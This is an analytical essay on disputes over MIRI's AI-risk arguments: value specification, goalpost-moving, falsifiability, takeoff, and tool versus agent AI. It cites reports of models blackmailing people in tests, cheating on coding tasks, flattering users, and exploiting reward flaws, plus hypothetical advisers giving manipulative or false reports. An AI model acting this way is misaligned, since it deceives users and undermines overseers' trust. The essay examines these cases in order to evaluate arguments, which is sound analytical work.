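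Barnett's other quotation from 2016 is his weakest. In a paper on value learning, Soares had written that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Barnett took GPT-4 to be doing much of that task already. But Soares was discussing how to find the part of an AI's world model that represents a person's preferences and connect it to the AI's own goals. That connection would have to survive even as the AI went from a simple model of the person to one made of cells and atoms. Soares gives the example of an AI that is supposed to make diamonds and recognises them by their carbon atoms. If it learns that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons, it may no longer find any "atoms" in its model, and so lose track of its goal. GPT-4's ability to answer ethical questions in English doesn't solve that problem. Soares also warns in the abstract that a machine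 able to understand its designers' intentions wouldn't necessarily act on them.

The texts from 2017 support Barnett more. MIRI's technical agenda of that year calls it implausible, if not impossible, to write out an operator's full intentions in machine-readable form, even for simple tasks, and concludes that an AI must learn them. But it also says plainly that an AI must not only work out what people intend but also be built to pursue it. In his Google talk, Soares said that the critical work was "mostly in designing an effective value learning process" and in connecting the result properly to the part of the AI that chooses actions, two jobs that he drew as separate arrows.

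Yudkowsky told Barnett that MIRI was "always in every instance" talking about getting values into an AI's preferences. That is hard to reconcile with Soares's two arrows, finding the right function and making an AI follow it, unless "preferences" covers both. Bensinger's account of the vocabulary helps explain the confusion. He said that in 2014 MIRI reluctantly settled on "value specification" as the name for whatever would remain of alignment once people could reliably get an AI to maximise something simple like diamonds. He remembered this as a smallish part of the problem, and thought MIRI's use of the term had been needlessly confusing.

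The cauldron example from the same talk led to a similar dispute. Bensinger said the puzzle was that nobody could write down a formal description of an optimiser that would fill the cauldron and stop without serious side effects. He said it had never been a prediction that AI would misunderstand "fill the cauldron". A commenter replied that MIRI had nevertheless said people didn't know how to direct a general AI to do simple, everyday tasks safely, and argued that GPT-4 was roughly such an AI. Both points are fair. Nobody has produced the formal description, but developers can get a good deal of limited, useful work out of fairly general systems without one.

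On Arbital, a reference site for which Yudkowsky wrote many of the pages on alignment, Barnett found a description of the function MIRI wanted. It would take a complete physical description of the universe and return people's true notion of value, and as of 2017 no formal proposal for obtaining one had survived criticism. GPT-4 can do much less than that, since it judges descriptions in words about as well as a person does. But Arbital also discussed AIs built for limited tasks. It described the problem of telling one how to cure cancer without killing patients as easier than specifying all of human value but "still difficult". GPT-4's ability to work out what a user means is real progress on that smaller problem. Another passage says that making a good AI is foreseeably hard "because niceness requires a lot of work to specify", which is very close to what Barnett said MIRI had believed.

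MIRI's writers claimed until at least 2017 that specifying values was hard and that it mattered. The 2023 replies made this sound like a smaller part of their case than it appears in the earlier texts. They did not change their position on understanding, because the 2016 and 2017 texts already say that an AI could grasp people's intentions without acting on them. The texts don't settle how good the function specifying those values had to be. Barnett measured GPT-4 against an ordinary person, while Soares wanted a function that would stay good even when a superintelligence pursued it with full effort. None of the passages they argued over gives a test for choosing between these standards.

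## How to test a charge of goalpost-moving

Goalpost-moving means changing what a claim requires after evidence arrives, without saying so. An accuser has to show what the claim first required, that the requirement changed, and that the claimant didn't admit it. The 2023 quarrel between Barnett and MIRI stalled on the first point, because the old texts never specified how good a description of human values had to be. Research by philosophers and psychologists on how people revise theories and remember predictions helps distinguish clarifying a claim from changing it.

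### Repairs that predict something new

The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued in 1970 that scientists rarely drop a theory because of one bad result, and that they are often right not to. They keep its central claims, which he called the "hard core", and change the assumptions around them. Lakatos called such a change progressive if it leads to predictions that nobody otherwise had reason to make, and at least some of them come true. He called it degenerating if it only accounts for the results that caused the trouble.

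In the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. He calculated where it should be, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within one degree of that spot. Le Verrier later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Nobody found Vulcan, and in 1915 Einstein explained the oddity with a new theory of gravity. Both of Le Verrier's proposals were respectable when he made them, because each gave astronomers a place to look. If he had answered every failed search by claiming that Vulcan was smaller and dimmer than he had thought, he would have been protecting the theory without learning anything.

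Lakatos set no time limit for a theory to pass his test. Paul Feyerabend objected that a degenerating theory may always recover, so the test can't establish when to give up on one. The test can still show that a particular repair hasn't passed so far.

### How knowing the outcome changes what people remember

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes three experiments with students in Israel. In the first, students read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group estimated the probability of four possible outcomes without knowing which had happened. Four other groups read the same account and were also told which outcome had happened, a different one for each group, so three of these groups were told a false outcome.

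In all 24 comparisons, students who had read an outcome gave it a higher average probability than students who hadn't. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points. In one group, reading that the British had won raised the average probability of a British victory from 33.8% to 57.2%. The outcome also affected how relevant students found particular facts. They rated the relevance of a sentence about British officers learning caution "only after sharp reverses" at 5.78 out of 7 if they believed the British had won, and at 4.11 if they believed the Gurkhas had.

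In the second experiment, 80 students read an ending and tried to answer as if they didn't know it. The difference shrank only to 9.2 points. In the third, 94 students guessed how other students, who didn't know the ending, had answered. Those who had read an ending put its probability 8.7 points higher than those who hadn't.

Fischhoff also summarises a study of people who made predictions just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Up to six months later, they remembered their probabilities as higher than they had been for events they believed had happened, and lower for events that hadn't.

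Today's reader of a 2007 essay about AI is in much the same position as the students in the second experiment. The finding about relevance may matter most, because arguments over old texts are often about which sentences were central. The bias can lead an author to remember having expected what happened, and a critic to think the author should obviously have seen it coming.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a replication database, lists one successful replication of this experiment and two failed ones. The successful study, from 2021, had 890 participants and found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations. The failed studies, from 2024 and 2025, also examined symptoms of depression. So hindsight bias is a good reason to check a memory against a document, but not to assume that the memory is wrong.

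### Excuses and retreats

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) he listed the ways in which they defended forecasts that had failed:

- The conditions attached to the forecast never came about.
- An outside shock intervened.
- The predicted event almost happened.
- It will still happen, only later.
- Politics is too chaotic for anyone to predict.
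- It was the right mistake to make, because the opposite mistake would have been worse.
- Something improbable simply happened.

Any of these can be true. An expert who predicted that a reform would make an economy collapse wasn't wrong if the reform never passed. Tetlock was suspicious because experts accepted such arguments much more readily when their own forecasts had failed than when they had come true.

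In 2005 the philosopher Nicholas Shackel described another manoeuvre, which he named the motte-and-bailey after a type of medieval castle. The bailey is pleasant land that is hard to defend, and the motte is a cramped tower that is easy to defend. Someone using the manoeuvre argues for a bold claim, retreats to a modest one when challenged, and returns to the bold one once the critic has left.

The **orthogonality thesis** can be abused in this way. Its modest form is that an AI of any level of intelligence could in principle have almost any goal. Newcomers often take this to mean that training will give an AI a random goal, which doesn't follow. A writer who defends only the modest claim and then relies on the bolder one is making Shackel's manoeuvre. But nobody has retreated if different people defend the two claims, or if one person openly defends both. When a critic accused a MIRI employee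 of switching between "AI will be hard to make safe" and "AI will probably kill everyone", the employee replied that he held both. That answers the charge of retreating, but he still needed a separate argument for the second claim.

### What a rereading costs

If defenders reread a theory so that it no longer applies to a test, they also give up any support the test could have given it. Suppose that, on one theory, present training methods give AIs goals nobody intended, while on a rival theory the methods mostly work. A company is about to test a new model for serious misbehaviour. If the rival theory is right, there is a 40% chance that the test will find some. If the pessimistic theory is right, and it makes a definite prediction about present models, the chance is 80%. But if its defenders later say that it was only ever about much more capable AI, the chance on their theory is also 40%,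 and the result can't favour either theory over the other.

A reader who starts out thinking the theories equally likely can work out the new probability by Bayes' rule. After misbehaviour, the definite version of the pessimistic theory has a probability of

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) = 67%.

These invented numbers give the following results:

| Reading of the pessimistic theory | Chance of misbehaviour if it is true | Its probability after misbehaviour | Its probability after good behaviour |
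|---|---|---|---|
| Definite | 80% | 67% | 25% |
| Only about much more capable AI | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Unclear, so each reading gets half the weight | 60% | 60% | 40% |

Under the rereading, the theory no longer falls to 25%, but it also loses its rise to 67%. The same would happen with other numbers, because the chances of good and bad behaviour add up to 100%, so a theory that made good behaviour more likely must have made bad behaviour less likely.

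Someone could cheat by using the definite reading whenever a model misbehaves and the cautious one whenever it behaves well. The theory's probability could then rise to 67% but never fall below 50%. An honest reader can't expect that before the test. On the definite reading, the overall chance of misbehaviour is 60%, so the expected probability after the test is 0.6 × 67% + 0.4 × 25%, or 50%, the same as before. If some results would raise a theory's probability and none would lower it, someone is changing the reading to suit the result.

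### Is the case for doom unfalsifiable?

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made a broader charge than Barnett had in 2023. The three founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, and critics had told them their work would destroy the world. They were responding to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that AIs trained by anything like present methods will acquire preferences very unlike ours and, once powerful enough, kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett and colleagues complain that the book supports this claim with parables and an analogy to evolution. They call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions about future superintelligence but none about earlier systems.

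Barnett and colleagues add that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee language models or predict that models this capable would be easy to make friendly, yet always say their theory allowed for the new evidence. They don't decide whether the two men reinterpret their old claims or made them too vague in the first place, because they think the result is the same. The theory does deserve the same credit either way, but a charge of goalpost-moving requires an earlier claim that was clear enough to change, and the essay doesn't compare any early text with a later one. It therefore supports a charge of vagueness better than one of goalpost-moving.

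The book's online supplement cites six examples of behaviour by existing AIs, including models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks or flattered users excessively. Yudkowsky and Soares say this is what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. They also say a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, because its developers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but that nobody should believe this without specific evidence. This comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because we know from long experience that office workers hardly ever poison each other, and we have no such experience of AIs that could gain by betraying people.

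Yudkowsky and Soares can consistently treat bad behaviour as stronger evidence than good behaviour, but good behaviour still counts as some evidence against them. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of some striking misbehaviour if they are right and a 2% chance if they are wrong. One case of it multiplies the odds in their favour by five. A model without it multiplies them by 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92. Eight such models would roughly halve the odds, if their behaviour were independent. A fair list of evidence would therefore include the models that behaved well.

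Barnett and colleagues have a similar problem. They say that all six kinds of behaviour are "distinctly human", and so fit a theory of human drives better. But humans are sometimes kind, sometimes blackmail each other and sometimes admire Hitler, so this theory rules out very little either. The supplement also mentions that AIs can act in alien ways when given strange inputs designed to confuse them. Barnett and colleagues reply that a superintelligence is unlikely to face such inputs. That may be true, but they don't say what behaviour would count as alien when the inputs are ordinary.

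They make one claim that researchers can test on existing models. Natural selection can shape behaviour only through genes, while training adjusts every weight in a network directly, so they expect an AI's behaviour to follow closely from what developers train it on. A simple version of this claim doesn't fit the finding that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also produced several other bad behaviours. But the effect disappeared when users in the training examples had asked for insecure code, which supports the claim because developers could learn to anticipate that pattern.

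Supporters of the book have also claimed credit for predicting that AIs would exploit flaws in their reward. Lakatos would ask whether anyone else already expected this. A commenter replying to Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed to a 1998 paper about a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle. The researchers rewarded it for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it went round in circles. In 2004 a Lego robot that earned rewards for staying on a track learned to drive up and down one straight section. Yudkowsky and Soares may have been right about how serious the problem would become, but they can't claim its existence as a novel prediction.

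### Predicting the end without the path

Yudkowsky's usual answer to the charge of unfalsifiability is that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. Nobody can predict which moves the chess program Stockfish will make against an ordinary player, but anyone can predict that it will win. A defender added the example of a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute. A physicist can't predict when it will decay, but can be almost certain that it will do so within an hour.

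These examples show that the answer is possible in principle, but critics object that good theories about endpoints usually also make some predictions about the path. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can also say where telescopes should see it next month. Climate scientists can't forecast the weather on a given day in 2100, but they forecast the climate for 2040 and 2070 as well as for 2100. Even the atom has a predictable path in a sense, because about half of a large number of such atoms should decay in the first minute. We are also confident about Stockfish because it has won many games, and about the atom because physicists have measured many others.

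Despite this objection, a warning can be sound without a timetable. People could reasonably guess from watching birds that flying machines were possible, centuries before anyone knew how to build one. But "flying machines are possible" is a much weaker claim than "the first flying machine will kill everyone". A theory that predicts a more specific endpoint has to explain more about how things get there, and some of that process should be visible earlier.

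One of MIRI's defenders replied that falsifiability is a relation between theories, so if optimists and pessimists make the same predictions about today's AI, its good behaviour isn't evidence for the optimists over the pessimists. That is correct, and it matches the 50% results in the table. But much of the argument is about which theory deserved more belief to begin with, and the reply doesn't settle that.

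### Regrading a list from 2022

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which gives 43 reasons to expect that building general AI would kill everyone by default. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had long argued with him, replied a week later and agreed with about half of them. In spring 2026 a LessWrong user who wasn't an alignment researcher went through the list again and graded points that seemed to have implications for existing models. The reviewer still agreed with most of the list, but complained that much of the argument depended on undefined phrases such as "sufficiently powerful" and "far out-of-distribution".

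Some of the disagreements were easy to settle by reading further. The reviewer marked down Yudkowsky's claim that people can't simply decide not to build general AI, and noted that he now campaigns for a treaty to stop it. A commenter quoted the rest of the passage, where Yudkowsky had written that joint restraint would only delay the danger unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide. This exception was in the original text, so he hadn't added it later.

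Another dispute was about Yudkowsky's remark that nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. The reviewer called this wrong in the sense that mattered, because companies spend billions on training for particular skills, and models improve much faster at those skills than at others. A commenter replied that Yudkowsky obviously knew a chess program can play only chess, and meant that any AI good enough to do the safety work people need would also be good at dangerous things. The reviewer admitted having distorted the claim in one hasty comment, though not in the original review. The two then looked for a question they could answer with data: how much of the improvement from training on software carries over to other work. They had no figures from the companies, but by Lakatos's standard this was progress, because they had turned a quarrel about wording into something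 researchers could measure.

The reviewer also thought that Christiano had made more testable predictions than Yudkowsky, and better ones. For example, Christiano had expected AIs trained on many short tasks to become useful first by working closely with people. But Yudkowsky had made some testable predictions too. In 2021 he gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Christiano gave less than 8%. AIs did so that year, which favours Yudkowsky by about two to one. A commenter recalled that Yudkowsky had also bet against researchers finding, by the end of 2026, a useful pattern inside a language model with a meaning that would have been unfamiliar to AI researchers in 2006.

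The commenters disagreed most about **takeoff**, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. One recalled that around 2018 they had found it completely implausible that a "seed AI" would improve itself within days or months, before anything else came close. People now told this commenter that MIRI had never predicted this and had only declined to rule it out. Another found some support for that in a 2008 paper in which Yudkowsky didn't commit to a speed but stressed preparing for the fastest plausible case.

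The first commenter claimed that deferring to MIRI's writing would have led to bad predictions, without claiming to know what Yudkowsky had meant. Checking what a text led readers to predict is a useful test because it doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. If careful readers regularly drew the same false prediction from a text, its author should take some of the blame, even if the text never quite stated it. If we reread MIRI as only declining to rule out a takeoff within days, a slower takeoff counts little against it, but MIRI would also deserve less credit if a takeoff that fast happened.

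The meaning of "slow" changed too. Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. By this definition, a takeoff lasting several years could count as fast, though it would have seemed slow compared with the old picture of days or months. According to one commenter, by 2026 Christiano gave a slow takeoff, as he defined it, only a 40% chance. Anyone who compares old and new arguments about takeoff has to check which definition each writer was using.

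### When sceptics drop a test

People who doubt that machines are intelligent also face the charge of moving the goalposts. The "AI effect" is a tendency to decide, once a machine can do a task, that the task never needed intelligence. Around 1970 the computer scientist Larry Tesler remarked that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet.

In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence and might get bored with the game. After IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion in 1996, he told *The New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He openly changed his standard for intelligence, which makes the change a correction rather than goalpost-moving. He also had a good reason to change it, because Deep Blue played well by searching through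 enormous numbers of positions and couldn't do much else.

A later example is less clear. In 2011 Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense based on sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", where the system has to work out which object is too big. By 2019 language models were getting more than 90% of these questions right. Many researchers concluded that the test was easier than it had looked, not that machines now had common sense. They had some evidence for this, since models could exploit patterns in the wording.

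A sceptic who decides that passing a test is no evidence of common sense also has to stop treating earlier failures as evidence against it. But passes and failures need not count equally. Suppose a system with common sense would pass 99% of the time, and a system without it would pass half the time by using shortcuts. A failure then divides the odds that the system has common sense by 50, while a pass only about doubles them. So a sceptic can reasonably give failures more weight than passes, but can't reasonably ignore the passes.

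Accusations against sceptics can also be hasty. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* quotes the technology writer Ed Zitron, who asked what would happen if everyone really were using AI, and suggested, "Some engineers do some stuff faster?" The journalist Matthew Zeitlin accused AI sceptics of shifting the goalposts, because Zitron was describing a productivity gain. Zeitlin had a point about Zitron's argument, but to show that Zitron had changed his position, Zeitlin would need an earlier statement in which Zitron denied that such gains were possible.

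One of MIRI's defenders complained that "everyone else" first said that general AI wasn't coming and wouldn't kill everyone if it did, then conceded the first point and called the danger unfalsifiable. Some people may have done this, but a group can seem to change its position when different members speak at different times. Supporting the charge therefore requires two statements from the same person.

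### An accuser who checked

In a late 2025 discussion of MIRI's fundraising, Yarrow Bouchard, who had also encouraged people to share the Mechanize essay, accused Yudkowsky of changing his mind without explanation. She recalled him saying on Facebook around 2015 or 2016 that symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and symbols, was more likely to lead to general AI than deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. Since his later warnings were about deep learning, she asked why his conclusions had stayed the same.

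Another commenter quoted a 2008 essay in which Yudkowsky had dismissed old-fashioned symbolic AI as a route to general intelligence, no matter how large the computer. Bouchard at first stood by her memory. Someone else asked her to find the Facebook post. On 18 January 2026, after finding the old exchanges, she added notes to several of her comments saying that she had misremembered important details and that readers should treat her recollections as unreliable.

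Her correction removed the evidence for one accusation, but Yudkowsky had still been wrong about neural networks. In a 2023 interview with Lex Fridman, he said he hadn't expected more layers of transformers, the kind of network used in language models, to lead all the way to general AI. GPT-4 had already gone further than he thought the approach would go. He said the right response was to say "oops", and agreed that his intuition had been wrong.

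## The argument over whether AI would remain a tool

The first claims in the dispute about tools are fairly easy to establish. Karnofsky set out his position in one essay in May 2012, and Yudkowsky answered it within two months.

### Karnofsky's proposal

Karnofsky's main example was Google Maps. The program scores several routes on things like distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A user who dislikes that route can change the settings and get another. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect trickery from such a program, because nobody had designed it to make people take a particular route.

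He thought a general AI could work in the same way. In his account, a tool and an agent make the same calculation from a fixed set of data and differ only in the last step, when the tool reports the best action and the agent carries it out. If programmers can write the calculation separately from that step, as he believed they could with nearly all modern software, they can choose which last step to use. He also suspected, without great confidence, that intelligence always involves listing and scoring possible actions before taking one. He concluded that a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work".

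People had already given him reasons to expect agents. Some thought general AI would come from a program that rewrote its own code, and that this would turn it into an agent. He replied that programmers could put a tool through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and get a better tool. Others said a tool would have to collect data itself. He answered that it could recommend what to collect, and that people could gradually stop reviewing particular kinds of request once they had seen that this worked.

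Still others expected people to build agents deliberately, in a race for power. Karnofsky didn't deny this, but he argued that anyone that reckless would also ignore whatever theory of safe goals the Singularity Institute produced. He thought the remedy was to stop such people from launching agents.

The essay combines three claims that need different kinds of evidence:

- *Tools will come first:* developers will have a general AI that can run as a tool before they have one that works only as an agent.
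- *Tools will suffice:* people can get most of what they want from AI without letting it act.
- *Tools are safe,* or at least much safer than agents. Karnofsky did call them dangerous.

If tools come first but don't suffice, people will soon replace them. Karnofsky said least about this possibility. He thought a tool would be extraordinarily useful, partly because it could help researchers design a safe agent and test any proposed utility function before giving it to an agent. Tools would only have to suffice for a while to serve that purpose.

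### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) mostly attacked the claim about safety. He thought that "show me a plan, but don't do anything" sounded simple only because it was in English. Karnofsky had once sketched a tool as a short program that predicts and scores the outcome of every possible action, then reports the one with the best score. Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody knew how to build the parts that would understand what the user wants, predict outcomes, search for plans and explain the result.

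The search is hard because no program can check every action. A computer can calculate exactly what any sequence of moves will do to a Rubik's Cube, yet researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find an algorithm that solves every position in 20 or fewer. A general planner would need shortcuts, so its answer would depend partly on which plans its search happened to find easily. To outdo people on such problems, it would also have to do original research and write its own programs, which would make it much less like Google Maps.

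Explaining the plan is hard too. The full explanation of why the chess computer Deep Blue moves a pawn is a tree of billions of positions. A planner might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and people might have to take the plan on trust because they couldn't check that the protein would fold as predicted.

Designers could tell the program to choose reports that people understand, but then they have to decide what makes a report good. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program answers that death is certain and near. The patient then commits suicide, which ends the disease at no cost and makes the prediction come true. If the program instead scores only the final outcome, it may report something false because that leads the user to act in a way that scores well. If it scores the user's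 happiness, it may persuade the user to take drugs. Yudkowsky didn't say that any particular failure was certain.

These failures all require a program that chooses what to report for its effect on the reader. Karnofsky had ruled that out, since his tool would display its results by a fixed procedure that did not maximise anything. In the comments, he applied this to AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent. He suggested that if someone developed an efficient approximation of AIXI, it could calculate a plan, print it by a fixed method and answer questions about the plan's effects. People would adjust the program until its plans looked safe, and only then carry one out by other means.

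Yudkowsky replied that AIXI could represent the world in any terms and that its plans were raw output signals, so no simple printing procedure would make them readable. Even to answer a question about a plan's effects, the program would have to know which effects matter. Suppose one way of rescuing a grandmother from a fire destroys her music collection. A program that doesn't know people value music might not mention the loss, while one that listed every physical effect would never finish.

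Karnofsky answered that Google Maps already handles a small version of this problem. He couldn't have made sense of its internal calculations, but the map let him understand the result. Yudkowsky thought the comparison was too weak to support much, since even the winning entry in Netflix's competition to predict film ratings had blended 107 algorithms. Karnofsky guessed that its makers had good ways of seeing why it recommended what it did. Neither had evidence about how well people could understand a general planner. Language models have since made the grandmother problem easier, because they can identify what people tend to care about, but a plan can still be too complicated for anyone to check.

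Yudkowsky also denied that tools were the natural default. Without human approval, computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix, and factory robots and high-frequency trading programs act. He argued that software that makes suggestions seems typical because it is the software people notice. He added that AI pioneers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky hadn't thought of tools as the obvious solution. A commenter replied that two other well-known researchers, Andrew Ng and Jeff Hawkins, considered tools the most likely approach.

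The lists of names don't settle much. The examples of software are better evidence because they show that people let programs act unchecked when checking isn't worth the effort. But each of those programs takes a narrow range of familiar actions, so we can't infer that people would give a general planner the same freedom.

Yudkowsky's remaining argument was about his own institute. He thought that building a safe tool would take nearly the same skills as building a safe agent, because both systems would have to model the world and identify the user within it. He allowed that a tool might be the best design, but argued that it wasn't obviously safe and that developers wouldn't necessarily build one.

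### What human approval costs

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that people will replace tools with agents even if tools work. The economic half of the argument relies on **Amdahl's law**, which says that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time. If a human overseer takes up half the time a trading program needs to make a decision, improving the program cannot more than double the speed of the whole process.

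The effect is larger in long tasks. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an AI needs 400 steps to find and fix a fault in a company's software, and a person takes 30 seconds to approve each step. The approvals would add 3 hours and 20 minutes.

| AI's time per step | No approval | Approval of 10 risky steps | Approval of every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 20 minutes | 25 minutes | 3 hours 40 minutes |
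| 0.3 seconds | 2 minutes | 7 minutes | 3 hours 22 minutes |

If the AI takes *a* seconds per step and the reviewer takes *h*, approving every step makes the task 1 + *h*/*a* times as long. That is 11 times with the slower AI and 101 times with the faster one. Making the AI ten times faster saves the company that requires approval only 18 minutes.

Approval also prevents mistakes. Suppose each step has a 0.1% chance of a serious mistake. The chance of at least one in 400 steps is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 33%. A reviewer who catches 90% of mistakes reduces this to about 4%. If each approval takes 30 seconds and the reviewer's time costs $60 an hour, 400 approvals cost $200, so approval is worth the money if a serious mistake would cost more than about $690 (200/0.29). If the AI becomes ten times as reliable, approval is worth the money only if a serious mistake would cost more than about $5,700.

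As AI gets faster and more reliable, companies have less reason to pay people to approve every step. They will also tend to stop too early, because they count their own losses but not the harm to others. The reviewer may also catch fewer than nine mistakes in ten. Gwern points out that people check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it, and that human involvement can make results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, human judgement was valuable at first. From about 2007, human errors increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

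The middle column of the table shows a weakness in the economic argument. Approving only the riskiest steps takes very little time, provided that someone can tell in advance which ones they are. A Google Maps user can approve a whole route at once, but that isn't possible with the software fault, because what the AI should do at step 200 depends on what it found at step 199. The economic argument is strong against tools that wait for permission at every step, and much weaker against agents that must stop before doing something irreversible. Those are still agents, though, so the argument does count against Karnofsky's claim that tools will suffice.

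### Do agents also learn better?

Gwern also argues that systems which choose their own actions become more intelligent. Suppose a program has to find a plastic's melting point to within one degree, in a range of 1,000 degrees. If it can choose each test, it can halve the remaining range every time and finish in ten tests, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If it has to learn from tests at random temperatures, it will need on the order of a thousand. Similarly, DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games of Go, but became superhuman only by playing against itself and exploring positions that no human game had contained.

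Gwern adds that an agent can always do a tool's job by choosing not to act. With enough experience to learn when acting is useless, it should therefore do at least as well as any tool.

This half of the argument supports a narrower conclusion than the essay's. AlphaGo played its practice games on simulated boards, and its makers could have had it display its moves for a person to consider. Many of Gwern's other examples of "actions" happen inside a program, as when a network chooses which part of an image to examine more closely. These examples are good evidence that the best tools will come from training that resembles an agent's, but they don't show that people have to let the finished system act in the world, except where the data it needs can come only from the world.

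But training of this kind weakens the claim that tools are safe. Karnofsky's tool had no goals because programmers had written its calculation and its display as separate steps. A network that has learned to get results may not have such separate steps. Gwern warns that a capable tool would have to plan how to answer questions, and might find dangerous strategies in the process.

### Drexler's bounded services

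K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his ideas about nanotechnology, later defended a different alternative to the all-purpose agent. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) described a future of "comprehensive AI services", in which many systems each do a bounded task with limited resources. A translation service might draw on more knowledge of history and chemistry than any human has, but its job would end when it had translated the text. Some services, such as self-driving cars, would act in the world. Others would design, test and update new services, until together the services could do anything people wanted.

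Drexler concluded that nobody would have a strong practical reason to build a single, self-modifying general agent. He changed Karnofsky's question by focusing less on whether an AI acts than on how far its goals extend in time and scope.

Drexler had a reasonable answer to the problem of speed. People can set a system's objectives and monitor its results without approving every step. Missile defence may require decisions faster than any human can make them, but a government can take months to choose a strategy that authorises quick responses in advance. An AI good enough to make excellent strategic decisions could also offer leaders a set of excellent options, and he expected leaders to keep that choice for themselves.

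Drexler also had a partial answer to Yudkowsky's worry about manipulative reports. Suppose an adviser can recommend one of two plans, each of which has value only if the client follows it. One is worth 10 and has a 50% chance of being followed. The other is worth 6 but is more appealing, so it has a 90% chance. An adviser that maximises the expected result recommends the more appealing plan, because its expected value is 5.4 (0.9 × 6) and the other's is 5 (0.5 × 10). Drexler proposed scoring each plan as if the client will follow it. The better plan then scores 10 and the other 6, and the adviser gains nothing from making either more persuasive.

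This removes one incentive to manipulate people, but it doesn't help if the scores are wrong, as in the example of the patient. Drexler acknowledged that the options still need careful assessment. He also expected competition to favour advisers that tell customers what they like to hear.

The researcher Richard Ngo discussed the model with Drexler several times and remained sceptical. Ngo (2019), in *Comments on CAIS*, agreed that specialised services would probably replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone built one system that was superhuman at nearly everything. But he thought that powerful services would be hard to make safe individually, and that weak ones would be hard to combine into something that could compete with a unified agent.

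Ngo used his own essay as an example. To write it, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise that impression as he went. He couldn't see how to divide this work between a service that understood ideas and one that wrote essays. Another service would have to coordinate the rest, and it would need broad knowledge and long-term plans, which is roughly what Drexler hoped to avoid. Language models later supported Ngo's doubt about dividing the work, since a single network can translate, write code and discuss philosophy.

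The two also disagreed about whether people would stay in charge. Ngo argued that once a chief executive could no longer improve on an AI's advice, a company would have no reason to keep the executive. The company might then give the combined system an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous. Drexler is probably right that most executives would want to keep their authority, but shareholders and competitors also influence whether they can.

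Drexler wrote that people would probably build general agents unless someone actively prevented it, and that AI services would make them easier to build. He hoped that by then people would have powerful services to help them manage the danger. So even if he was right that general agents offer little extra value, that wouldn't be enough to keep people from building them.

### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

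Karnofsky, the best-known advocate of the original proposal, had stopped supporting it by the time Drexler published. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) recalled that he had long wondered why so few AI experts worried about alignment. He had guessed that they had good reasons, perhaps including the difference between tools and agents.

He described what changed in a longer document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on machine learning. He got the impression that their colleagues weren't interested in these risks, or didn't want to seem unserious by discussing them, but had no particular rebuttal. When Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, he expected the field to ignore or attack it. Instead it attracted a good deal of praise, and none of the criticisms he saw from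 researchers used his argument about tools. That made him doubt that the distinction mattered.

He had also learned more about the technology. Reinforcement learning seemed to make an effective agent easier and quicker to build than an effective tool. Reinforcement learning and deep learning also seemed to make it extremely hard to see how a system reached its answers. In 2012 he had thought both problems possible but unlikely.

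The researchers' silence is weak evidence about any of the three claims. It did refute Karnofsky's explanation of why they weren't worried, but that explanation was about researchers, not AI. Their silence would be stronger evidence if they had thought hard about general AI and still seen no merit in the distinction. But Karnofsky also concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise, and that many of the points in Bostrom's book were new to the people who might have been expected to know them. This suggests that the researchers had barely considered the question.

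The point about reinforcement learning does bear on whether tools would come first. It was a forecast based on what looked promising in 2016, and it was only partly right, because the most capable general systems of the early 2020s first learned to predict text, and companies later turned them into agents.

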